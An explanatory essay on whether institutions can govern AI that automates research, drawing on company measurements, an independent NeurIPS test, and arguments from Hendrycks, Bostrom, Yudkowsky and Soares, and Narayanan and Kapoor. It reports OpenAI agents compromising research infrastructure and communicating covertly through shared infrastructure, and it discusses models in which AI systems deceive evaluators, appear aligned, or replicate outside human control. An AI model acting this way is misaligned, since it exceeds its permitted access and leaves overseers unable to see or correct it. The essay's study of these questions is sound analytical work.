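# Can human institutions and incentives govern AI that does expert-level research on its own?

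## What the question means and why automated research is a special case

Automated research is research in which AI systems choose, run and interpret the work with little or no human help. It could cover any science, but research on AI itself gets the most attention because a system that does it well can help build a more capable successor, which can then help build the next one. This process is called recursive self-improvement. The companies closest to it are frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models of their time. Whether anyone can govern what these companies are building depends on institutions, which are lasting sets of rules and the bodies that apply them, such as a law, an agency, a market, a treaty or a company's board.

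In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) described a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA, a term later writers still use. It means AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky expected many systems to share this work, rather than requiring one system to do everything. Some would write papers, some would criticize designs, some would judge whether a result is original, and some would manage the others, until their combined abilities covered everything that had once required a person. In his view, innovation is now limited by the supply of human minds, which grows slowly. Once machines can both have ideas and make more machines, new ideas lead to more researchers, who then produce more ideas.

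Karnofsky's argument depends on the word "all", and he knew it. In a later post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he said the weakest point in his argument was the possibility that AI might automate only 99% of the work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why this matters. If AI made 90% of a project instantaneous and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish at most ten times faster; at 99%, the limit is a hundred times. Anthropic has already run into a version of this. Human review has become the constraint as its model Claude writes more of the company's code, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The remaining human share also matters for governance, because the people doing it can see the work and refuse it. Full automation would remove both this check and the delay.

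### How far the systems have come

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The following figures are OpenAI's own. By mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps) for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the human total. People still steered the work, intervening at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's target date for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

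Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides an index of the same shift, based on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where humans play no part. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any measured area.

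Anthropic designed the measure that shows this steep rise and did the ratings itself. It based them on Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic had earlier tried to measure itself with a staff survey, which it included in its February risk report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, examined the report's research section and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the granularity of its questions and their framing.

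An independent test had much less encouraging results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments, and asked the original authors to grade the agent's work. One result scored 2 on a six-point scale and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

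The agents handled the engineering adequately but showed poor research judgment. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues whom the team had surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which one of the reviewing authors called "highly non-scientific". A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

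Two papers make a small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written them. A more important limitation, which Kirgis and colleagues also concede, is that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions rather than on raising a well-specified score. If most of it is raising scores, systems that fail as scientists could still speed up a laboratory a good deal. There is evidence that they do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, mostly thanks to AI, with human researchers still in control.

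Company claims and the outside test mostly agree on how much of the definition current systems meet. The systems can run research, but people still do most of the choosing and interpreting.

### What governing a technology involves

To govern a technology, people have to notice a danger, agree that it is one, decide what to do, enforce the decision, and correct it when it turns out to be wrong. A street of houses with wood stoves illustrates all five steps. Each household saves money by burning wood, and the smoke drifts over everybody. Economists call the smoke an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. The street also has a collective action problem, because each household gains by burning wood but all of them are worse off when everyone does it. A family that gives up its stove pays more for heat and still breathes the neighbors' smoke. So somebody has to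 measure the air, the residents have to accept that the smoke makes them cough, the council has to choose between a ban and a subsidy, and an inspector has to check chimneys. If a ban leaves the poorer houses cold, the council has to change it.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that it would soften the central commitment of its safety framework. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged that one company's pledge will not survive while its rivals have no such limits. By September senior people in the industry were asking for a joint response. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for a slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him. Jensen Huang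 of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed, The Indian Express reported. This dispute falls under the second of the five tasks, and nobody has yet decided or enforced anything.

Enforcement is also difficult because restricting one kind of model may shift work to others, as a small example from OpenAI suggests. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a computing service that it used for training. It paused some training and tightened controls on the rest, and on August 7 it further restricted its newest model, Astra. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training work fell by 59.2%. Work on other models expanded and offset about 85% of the drop, which OpenAI interprets as substitution. OpenAI could see every machine it owned, but an outside agency that restricted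 one kind of model would have to find out where the work had gone.

Timing makes all of this harder. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody yet knows its effects, but that by the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it and change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission that, in the early years of the motor car, took the worst problem to be the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge advised people to prefer choices that stay easy to reverse, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. His advice emphasizes correcting mistakes, the last of the five tasks.

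A related problem is regulatory lag, also called the pacing problem, which is the delay between a technical change and the rules that respond to it. It arises even when everyone knows the danger and has the power to act, because drafting, consultation, votes and court challenges take time. The length of the delay matters less than how much the technology changes in the meantime. If the pace of progress doubles, a rule that takes two years to write arrives after as much change as used to take four years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) opens with the judgment that governance frameworks and evaluation methods are struggling to keep pace with AI, though this is a general assessment and does not measure the lag.

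### Four features that set automated research apart

Cars, drugs and power stations raised problems of this kind, and institutions dealt with them more or less well. Automated research has four features that those technologies lacked or had only to a small degree.

A car plant makes cars that people designed, whereas automated research produces the designs themselves, including designs for better automated researchers. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that this differs in kind from past compounding progress, when computing power grew exponentially but the humans using it got no faster or smarter; how quickly AI could improve itself this way depends on bottlenecks such as experiment time, data and hardware. Even a speedup well short of an intelligence explosion would make regulation harder. Regulators may write a rule for one model and have to apply it to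 the next before anyone has learned the first model's effects. Discoveries outside AI would each bring another Collingridge dilemma, perhaps several in the same year. Mistakes would also be harder to correct, because withdrawing a flawed system does nothing about the systems it helped build.

A company can also run many copies of an automated researcher at once, whereas training a human scientist takes decades. Karnofsky pointed out that AI systems could make copies of themselves, some temporary, and run them at different speeds. Lermen roughly estimated that ten thousand agents, each producing about a thousand tokens (word fragments) a second, would write around a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time to follow the work would get through about a hundred million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output.

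The comparison is a little unfair, since no head of a laboratory reads everything the staff write. Supervisors read samples and rely on summaries. But at this scale machines have to do the sampling as well. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked their actions before execution, and a separate automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reached a person. Whether that is too few depends on how well the automated review picks out the transcripts a person needs to see, which can't be determined from these counts alone.

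Much safety law applies only once a product reaches the public, so it may never cover internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. In automated research, the consequential work happens at that stage. The models behind Anthropic's recent speed-up were unreleased, The Indian Express reported. Whether outsiders notice a danger then depends on what the company chooses to show them. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.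 His reasons may well be good, but they give developers the strongest cause to withhold the evidence a regulator would most want.

Secrecy matters between companies and countries too. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Any agreement to hold back would therefore need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying.

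Finally, automated research can replace the experts on whom oversight depends. Agencies, boards and courts seldom understand a frontier technology themselves, so they rely on people who work on it. Human code review now slows Anthropic down, but it also ensures that a person reads what the AI wrote, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to automate it. OpenAI reported that several of its teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and that attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting. One team stopped holding them. This is a sensible way to save time, but it gives researchers fewer occasions to look at each other's problems. Lermen adds that people who watch a competent automated process tend to stop checking it after the first few rounds come out right.

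AI reviewers might fill the gap, but the evidence on them is limited. In the NeurIPS test, the agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Since both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer recognized bad work or just rejected everything. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers they consulted.

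People who accept most of these facts still draw four different conclusions. The first is that competition between companies and states, together with the limits of human attention and foresight, will defeat any attempt at governance. The second is that institutions will adapt in time, as they have to earlier technologies, because people learn from failures and because companies, insurers, courts and governments have their own reasons to want control. The third is that institutions can cope only if developers halt the research or slow it through pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances. The fourth is that strong control is the greater danger, because the powers needed to police research this closely could entrench whoever holds them and deprive the world of the research's benefits.

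## The case that competition and human limits will defeat governance

Pessimists about governance can make their case without assuming that anyone is wicked or stupid. The strongest version has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The developer that first automates research gains most of the money and power, while everyone shares the harm if the work goes wrong.
2. Many companies and states can try, so one that holds back may simply hand the prize to a rival.
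3. Laws and treaties require many people to agree, and agreement takes longer than the technology takes to change.
4. Some errors are permanent, such as losing control of a system that can copy itself.
5. So, sooner or later, some developer will make a permanent error before any rule has stopped it.

The more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. If ten developers each have an 80% chance of holding back, and each decides independently, the chance that all ten do so is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. But developers watch one another, and a binding rule, or just confidence that rivals will stop, could lead all ten to hold back together. The argument also depends heavily on mistakes being permanent. If every mistake could be reversed, as a council can relax an overly harsh ban on wood stoves, the premises would predict damaging mistakes that institutions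 could learn from.

People who make this case often conflate three claims: that humans are morally unfit for such power, that competition rewards recklessness, and that large groups decide badly. Any of these could be true without the others. Well-meaning people can race to build AI if they distrust each other, and a developer with no rivals can still be short-sighted. The claims also call for different remedies.

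### Human nature

In the article *Unfit for the future*, the moral philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012) argue that human morality evolved in groups of no more than about 150 people with simple tools. People still care most about the near future and about those close to them, and they feel less responsible for a harm when many others contribute to it.

Technology makes these limits more dangerous because harming is easier than helping. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, point out that a driver could kill several people on any day, while most drivers never get a chance to save as many. Removing any one of the countless conditions a life depends on ends it, while protecting it requires keeping them all in place. They call the extreme case Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They already listed AI among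 the technologies that might give perhaps millions of people the power to destroy life on Earth. The philosopher John Harris objected that someone who kills a madman at the controls of a doomsday machine saves the world as quickly as the madman could have destroyed it. Persson and Savulescu replied that this saves the world only until the next threat.

Persson and Savulescu want research into changing human character through moral bioenhancement, meaning drugs, genetic selection or devices that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They don't expect it to be enough alone, and in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* they ask for cultural and social measures too. They also admit that the people developing these enhancements would have the same moral defects. Andersson (2014) makes that difficulty an objection to the whole proposal in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason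 It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*. Enhancement may also come too late for automated research. In 2012 Savulescu and Persson conceded that the science was in its infancy and might never work, while OpenAI is aiming for a full automated researcher by March 2028.

Their diagnosis also fits climate change, their main example, better than it fits AI. Billions of people burn fuel, each adding an amount too small to notice. There are only a few frontier developers, and none of their heads can think their company's share too small to matter. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* argues more generally that explaining the origins of people's dispositions does not settle the practical questions of whether those dispositions are undesirable and whether anyone can change them.

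Günther Anders, a German philosopher of the atomic age, worried that people can make things whose consequences they can't imagine or answer for. He called this the "Promethean gap". War on the Rocks, a website on security, applied the idea to an incident at OpenAI in 2026, when AI agents in cybersecurity tests found shared infrastructure and used it to communicate without permission. The messages had been visible inside the company since May, but OpenAI grasped their significance only after a security alert in July led to a wider investigation. Better morals would not have closed that gap, but drills, tests and staff assigned to follow up odd findings might have.

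Dario Amodei's doubts are more about institutions than character. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. In the essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that it is far from clear whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. He still thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

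### Competition

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects trouble even from developers with good intentions. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will subject AI to natural selection, which needs only three conditions:

- **Variation:** the systems differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later systems resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

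None of these requires biology. Companies build different models, reuse the data and designs of earlier ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes across a population. If successors inherit the trait faithfully, the equation reduces to:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the strength of the trait in each system, w is the number of copies or successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. A trait spreads whenever systems with more of it leave more successors, even if nobody intended it to.

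Hendrycks expects competition to favor selfish AI systems, meaning ones that spread their own information at the expense of others, with or without a conscious motive. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options and will sometimes win business that the first company's can't. Companies also drop human checks after months without an error, because checking costs money. The remedy is to change which systems succeed, through rules that bind every competitor or penalties that make reckless designs unprofitable. Hendrycks also proposes work on the systems' own motives and constraints, and he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the selection altogether.

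His critics mostly dispute his inference from selection to selfishness. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, say that AI development is more like breeding domestic animals than evolution in the wild, because people with foresight choose which systems to keep and can choose docile ones. Engineers also borrow ideas across rival product lines and redesign whole systems at once, whereas natural selection works best on small inherited variations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly concludes that selection for usefulness produces flattery and submission, which have their own dangers, but not a drive to dominate.

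Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) questioned why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions without a formal model. Two models have since appeared. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris replaces random mutation with a branching tree of possible designs. AI systems design their descendants, and humans decide how many resources each design receives. If deceiving the human evaluators makes a system more successful than its real ability alone would, selection favors both ability and deception. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human control as a penalty on the replication of systems that evaluators judge to be pursuing their own goals. Real systems might escape the penalty by appearing aligned or by replicating through channels that humans don't control.

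Models of this kind show what follows from their assumptions, but they can't be used to estimate how often deception is advantageous in practice. They suggest that domestication works only while the breeder can recognize the trait and decide which animals breed. Boudry and Friederich accept most of this, and agree that superintelligent systems that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could gravely endanger human societies. Automated research puts both of the breeder's abilities at risk, because AI systems would design their successors and do much of the checking.

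### Collective decisions

People with sound motives and sensible incentives would still have to agree on what to do. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary paper written with AI assistance, Dasdan (2025) describes when a collective action problem resists the usual solutions. The gain must be private and the loss shared, several independent actors must be able to harm one another through their choices, and agreements must be hard to enforce. The difficulty of enforcement makes this a failure of collective decision-making as well as a temptation.

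Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions, including verification, barriers to entry and the difficulty of separating civilian from military use, and concludes that AI is harder to govern on all of them. He also computes an index on which breakthroughs in AI are orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than climate change or nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful, but the size of the gap depends on how he scores each condition, so the index is more reliable for ranking these problems than for measuring how much they differ.

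Savulescu and Persson offer a separate reason to distrust majorities. According to the jury theorem, if voters judge independently and are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. A shared bias toward the near future could push each voter's chance of being right just below 50%, and the majority would then almost certainly be wrong. With 10,000 independent voters who are each right 49% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Real voters influence one another and seldom decide technical policy directly, so this calculation illustrates a danger rather than estimating it.

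If slow or weak collective decisions are the problem, the remedy is to build better ways to make and enforce them. Elinor Ostrom's research, which Dasdan surveys, found that communities can protect shared resources when the group is small, its boundaries are clear, members can monitor one another, and penalties rise with repeated offenses. Frontier AI development involves a small group but lacks most of the other conditions. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause in the most powerful AI development, but there was no body to monitor or penalize anyone, and no pause followed. War on the Rocks warns that the industry's calls for pacing in 2026 could become "performative restraint", in which companies announce limits but keep control over what the limits mean.

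### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom brings motives, incentives and weak institutions into a single framework. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

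As an example, he imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard couldn't have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If governments banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would try to guess why, and no government could collect all the glass. Soon anyone could destroy a city, and some of the world's billions of people would. In reality, physics has protected us from this, because nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

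Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

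- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

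He then separates four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A destructive technology is so easy to use that a few malicious people are enough | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so | Nuclear rivals who can each survive only by striking first |
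| 2b | Very many actors each do slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times as severe as the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated actors would miss | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

One of Bostrom's nuclear examples closely resembles a race to automate research. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom supposes instead that the calculations had left a 1% chance of ignition and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study. The project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would finish first. He classes this as Type 2a, because the disaster would result from the incentive to proceed despite a known risk.

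Bostrom considers restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing through extensive surveillance, and strong global governance. He doubts that changing motives would do much against Type 1 threats such as terrorism. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut that risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or thousands, and halving the group helps only if the number required lies between its old size and its new one. In Type 2a cases, shifting the attitudes of even a few powerful states could help a great deal, and presumably so could shifting those of a few powerful companies. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

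### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, are far more certain. They in effect regard superhuman AI as a black ball, and they titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* explains that their thesis applies to any company or group that builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like today's.

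*If Anyone Builds It* draws a different analogy with evolution than Hendrycks does. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet people came to care about friendship, love and family, and they embraced sex without reproduction as soon as technology allowed it. In *A lot of people want kids. So aren’t humans “aligned” with natural selection after all?*, it uses this example to argue that a trained system may end up caring about substitutes for what its trainers wanted. A careful company could then lose control as easily as a careless one.

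Yudkowsky and Soares are also pessimistic about institutions. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes enormous incentives, weak restraints, and industry leaders who voice fears of extinction while their companies keep racing. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, cites a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which claimed that humanity would not solve AI alignment "or even try very hard". Yudkowsky and Soares still call for collective action on an unprecedented scale.

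Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no evidence could count against such a story. Amodei's essay makes the related criticism that people who argue AI will inevitably seek power mistake a conceptual argument with hidden assumptions for a proof, and that the behavior of real systems has repeatedly contradicted such reasoning. Even *Book Review*, which is sympathetic, would add "probably" to the book's title.

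Their thesis also complicates the numbered argument. If everyone dies when anyone builds superintelligence, the winner of the race gains nothing, so a developer who believed this would have no selfish reason to race. The developers leading the race must therefore doubt the thesis or think they would be the exception. If that is why they keep racing, evidence for the thesis could do a lot of good, provided it arrived early enough and convinced every serious competitor.

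### Testing the argument

People have sometimes restrained tempting technologies. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, a fact Bostrom credits partly to treaties and nonproliferation efforts, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. So "someone will build it" is false if taken literally, and the pessimists need to explain why automated research would turn out differently.

The first argument is that governments have more to gain from automated researchers than from nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal brings security and status but costs money to keep, whereas an automated researcher could earn money from the start and also design weapons. A government that restrained it would give up economic growth along with military strength. Dasdan counts this among the main differences from earlier arms control.

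They can also point to how fast AI could change. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the superpowers reached a reasonably stable standoff only by the mid-1960s, about twenty years after Hiroshima, once each could rely on striking back after an attack. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters more for selection than the number of years, and AI generations could become very short. If so, institutions would have much less time than they had during the Cold War.

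This reply is reasonable, but it replaces a supposed law with an estimate of how large the prize is and how fast the process runs. So far the process is fast but still governable, since METR found human researchers still in control at Anthropic. The prize also doesn't always outweigh other concerns, as OpenAI's restrictions on Astra showed, although other training filled most of the gap.

Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, the order and timing still matter. It is better for protective technologies to come before the dangers they guard against, and a delay can help if society is getting better at handling such dangers. A developer that holds back for two years may not change who finally automates research, but it could give others time to build ways to check automated research.

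## The case that institutions will adapt in time

Holding back helps only if institutions use the extra time. Some optimists think they will, but doubt that anyone needs to hold back to give them time, because powerful technologies take decades to change how people live and work. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society slowly, as major technologies like electricity and the internet did, and that people can and should stay in control of it.

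### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages that are often lumped together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as coding tools. Adoption happens when people and organizations change how they work to use those products, and it is usually the slowest stage.

Electricity is the main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners had replaced their steam engines with electric motors and changed nothing else. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the production line and hired, trained and managed workers differently.

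Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Such failures make hospitals and regulators more cautious. Use can be limited even where less is at stake. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

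If this account is right, regulators only have to keep up with hospitals, banks and law firms, which is much easier than keeping up with the laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so there are many points at which somebody can step in.

Slow adoption may also reflect good judgment. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) pointed out that an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task. A business can use the first agent but has little use for the second, yet the benchmarks his team examined give both the same score. When the team measured reliability separately, they found that it had risen by only five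 or ten percentage points over about two years of model releases, while accuracy rose sharply.

### Resilience when forecasts are poor

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, because they distrust prediction. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor think has not happened, and most observers were surprised when flattering chatbots harmed some users' mental health. Preventing a danger requires identifying it in advance, but resilience is useful even when the forecast was wrong.

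The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, argues that society can strengthen its defenses against AI misuse without restricting access to AI. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their code automatically and issued repairs faster, and governments did not ration computers. Some of the testing tools were far better than any unaided human at finding flaws. Anyone, including attackers, could download them, but defenders gained from them too. The equivalent defenses against biological weapons are screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which help whether or not an attacker used AI.

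Preventing the spread of AI depends on a single barrier. The difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent barrier for AI. If a technical advance made powerful models cheap to train, a society that had relied on keeping them scarce would have little other protection.

They admit that the internet's adjustment was rough, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. They also admit that resilience needs legislatures, agencies and local bodies to act together, and that the US federal government is bad at this. So their remedy relies on the institutions whose ability to adapt is in doubt.

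Courts can adapt the law to new machines by applying old negligence rules, without waiting for a statute. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, recommends that legislatures add sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless they renew it, and require data on whether the law is working. He complains that many state AI bills do neither. Both measures make errors easier to correct, but legislatures still need a few years of data, and courts can't act until someone brings a case.

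### Research that never leaves the company

The most damaging objection is that automated research can skip the slow stage of adoption. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users set the pace, even if hospitals remain cautious. AI companies are the boldest users because they are lightly regulated, know the tools better than anyone, and can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. If Anthropic's ratings are sound, Claude came to lead a sizable share of the company's research within months, while electric motors took much longer to be adopted.

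Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a faster laboratory soon runs into limits outside it, which no improvement in an AI system's design can remove. A new drug needs clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Much professional knowledge exists only in people's heads and habits, so no model can read it. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades to improve because they gathered data on real roads, where a crash can kill.

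Narayanan also doubts that "recursive self-improvement" has a single meaning. At one extreme, a model proposes thousands of small changes to its successor and software keeps those that raise a score. Engineers have done simpler versions of this for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community. He expects early self-improvement to help most where a computer can check the result, as with speed and efficiency, and least with original ideas. The agents' poor judgment in the NeurIPS test fits that expectation, though Kapoor helped run the test.

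The AI Futures Project answers that the outside limits depend on how much a system learns from each example. A teenager learns to drive in a few months. If AI learned as efficiently, it would not need the two decades of road data that older systems did, and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. The group also expects very capable AI to help reduce bureaucratic delay.

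Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument for now on cures and economic growth, because nobody has shown how to run a ten-year trial in a week. Their position is weaker on harm. Breaking into a computer network needs no clinical trial, and they concede that an attacker can do damage without slow organizational adoption. Their claim that risk comes from deployment also applies inside the laboratory, because a company that sets thousands of agents to work on its own research has deployed them where no hospital, customer or professional body can step in.

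Their optimism about control also relies on a prediction that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. A human overseer is a poor safeguard if the system can persuade them to drop their objections. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique posted on a forum, argues that this prediction and a similar one about political forecasting have failed or soon will.

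Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. In the keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity. But the AI Futures Project predicts smooth growth that becomes very steep, so an institution that waits for a discontinuity before changing course might never see one.

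### Ostrom and the commons

Institutions can also adapt without a government leading them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people who shared a fishery, pasture or irrigation canal kept it from ruin. Many economists had assumed that only a central authority or private ownership could do that.

One of her cases was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers had competed, sometimes violently, for the best spots. They drew up a list of fishing sites, assigned them by lot each September, and moved every boat along one site a day, so that each had its turn at the good ones. Enforcement took almost no effort, because a fisher due at a good site would notice anyone who had taken it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, families could send to the summer pasture only as many cows as they could feed over the winter, and the official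 who fined cheats kept half the fine.

Ostrom also studied commons that collapsed, and from the comparison she drew eight design principles common to the lasting ones. Six of them bear most directly on AI:

| Design principle | Rival companies | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries on who belongs | Partly met: frontier developers are few, but others can join them | Partly met: the leading states are known, but none can shut another out |
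| Those who follow the rules help make them | Partly met: companies can write standards, but competition law limits deals between rivals | Met on paper: a treaty needs consent, which makes it slow |
| Monitoring by members or people answerable to them | Mostly fails: the work is secret and valuable | Fails unless states accept intrusive inspection |
| Penalties that start small and rise | Fails without a regulator or binding contract | Mostly fails: powerful states can refuse to pay |
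| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Partly met within one country | Mostly fails |
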